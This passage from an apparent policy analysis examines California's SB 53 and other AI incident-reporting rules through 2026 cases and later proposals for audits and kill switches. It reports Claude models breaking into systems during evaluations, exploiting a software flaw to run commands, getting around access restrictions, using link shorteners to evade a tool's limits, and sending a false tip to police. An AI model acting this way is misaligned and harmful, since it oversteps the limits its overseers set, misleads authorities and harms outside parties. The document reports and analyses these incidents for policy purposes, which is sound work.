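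Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This was far more thorough than SB 53 requires, but Anthropic used its own model to look for that model's misconduct. An outside group could test the result by reviewing a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

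A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, told the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

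The delay is roughly known for one of these cases. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", and the public account came even later.

SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour reporting duties almost certainly did not apply to the October cases, because Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have excluded them too. The EU expects developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but cases with minimal impact may not qualify as serious. If Anthropic assessed what the behaviour meant for catastrophic risk from internal use, it had to send California a summary, which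 would be confidential. The detailed public account was therefore probably voluntary, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements gave Anthropic a reason to word it carefully.

The time limits in California and New York run from discovery, so shorter deadlines would not have revealed the January break-in much sooner. If Anthropic had found a reportable incident on 20 August, it would have had until 23 August to tell New York and until 4 September to tell California. Those 12 days are few compared with the seven months it took to find the break-in. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models and search their records regularly.

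Another company's public disclosure and the need to prepare evidence for an outsider both helped incidents to surface. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, which is a change in conduct. Confidential reports to Cal OES could not have prompted that check unless officials had passed on the warning. However, news coverage of the attack might have prompted it even if OpenAI had published nothing.

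### Why the laws' effect is still unknown

Anthropic and OpenAI probably reported more publicly in 2026. Anthropic says it is trying to publish standalone reports on its models' behaviour more often, in addition to a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its governance framework. SB 53 may have encouraged some of this reporting, but so may the incidents, competition, customers and the approach of European fines.

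Researchers will find it hard to separate these causes. The states' different start dates are much less useful here than for data breach laws, because the large developers subject to New York's and Illinois's laws mostly had to comply with California's first. A drop in reported incidents after January 2027 could also come from either safer models or weaker monitoring. The yearly figures that Cal OES will publish from 2027 cover only critical safety incidents, so they may not include the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins.

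### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and others, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and governments can use that information to write better laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 passed, first set out this approach.

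On this view, the law could be worthwhile in its first year without reducing risk, but it had to produce good information, and its record there is mixed. The OpenAI case shows that a public framework can give watchdogs something to check. But the law's definition of an incident can also leave out the kind of evidence that legislators need, as it did with the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and that it needs more capacity to evaluate models.

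They also say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That describes the aim better than the first year's practice, because the Attorney General can investigate but SB 53 requires no routine inspections or audits. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, which could make it hard to find auditors with no ties to the companies they check.

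### Calls for stronger rules

In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack may have persuaded OpenAI that the rules were too weak. The company may also have expected stricter rules in any case and wanted to influence them, or to make sure that they applied to its competitors.

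State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies instead of letting each company write its own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models.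 The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

These proposals address two weaknesses from the first year. A minimum standard would stop companies from avoiding liability by promising very little, and wider incident reporting could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Independent testing would also be closer to the arrangements that improved accuracy in Gujarat, if developers do not choose lenient testers. Two recently signed California laws could support this. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models.

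Under a California bill on AI auditors, according to an Assembly analysis, a state commission would publish two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and a more demanding one for going well beyond them. Only specially qualified auditors could assess models against the higher standard. The commission could suspend auditors or remove them from the register. The threat of removal would give auditors a reason to be honest only if someone rechecked enough of their work to catch the careless ones.

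Others worry about the burden of such rules. When California consulted on its 2025 policy report, industry commenters asked for clear standards and warned that regulation could discourage open-source development, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Companies also fear losing trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's separate law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).

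These objections are fairly weak against SB 53, because it exempts smaller companies from its most demanding duties, accepts existing system cards and lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. They are stronger against the November recommendations. Minimum standards for all AI developers could reach small open-source projects, and testing at every stage would cost far more than writing a report. The legislature may soon have to decide which developers pose enough risk to justify that expense. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
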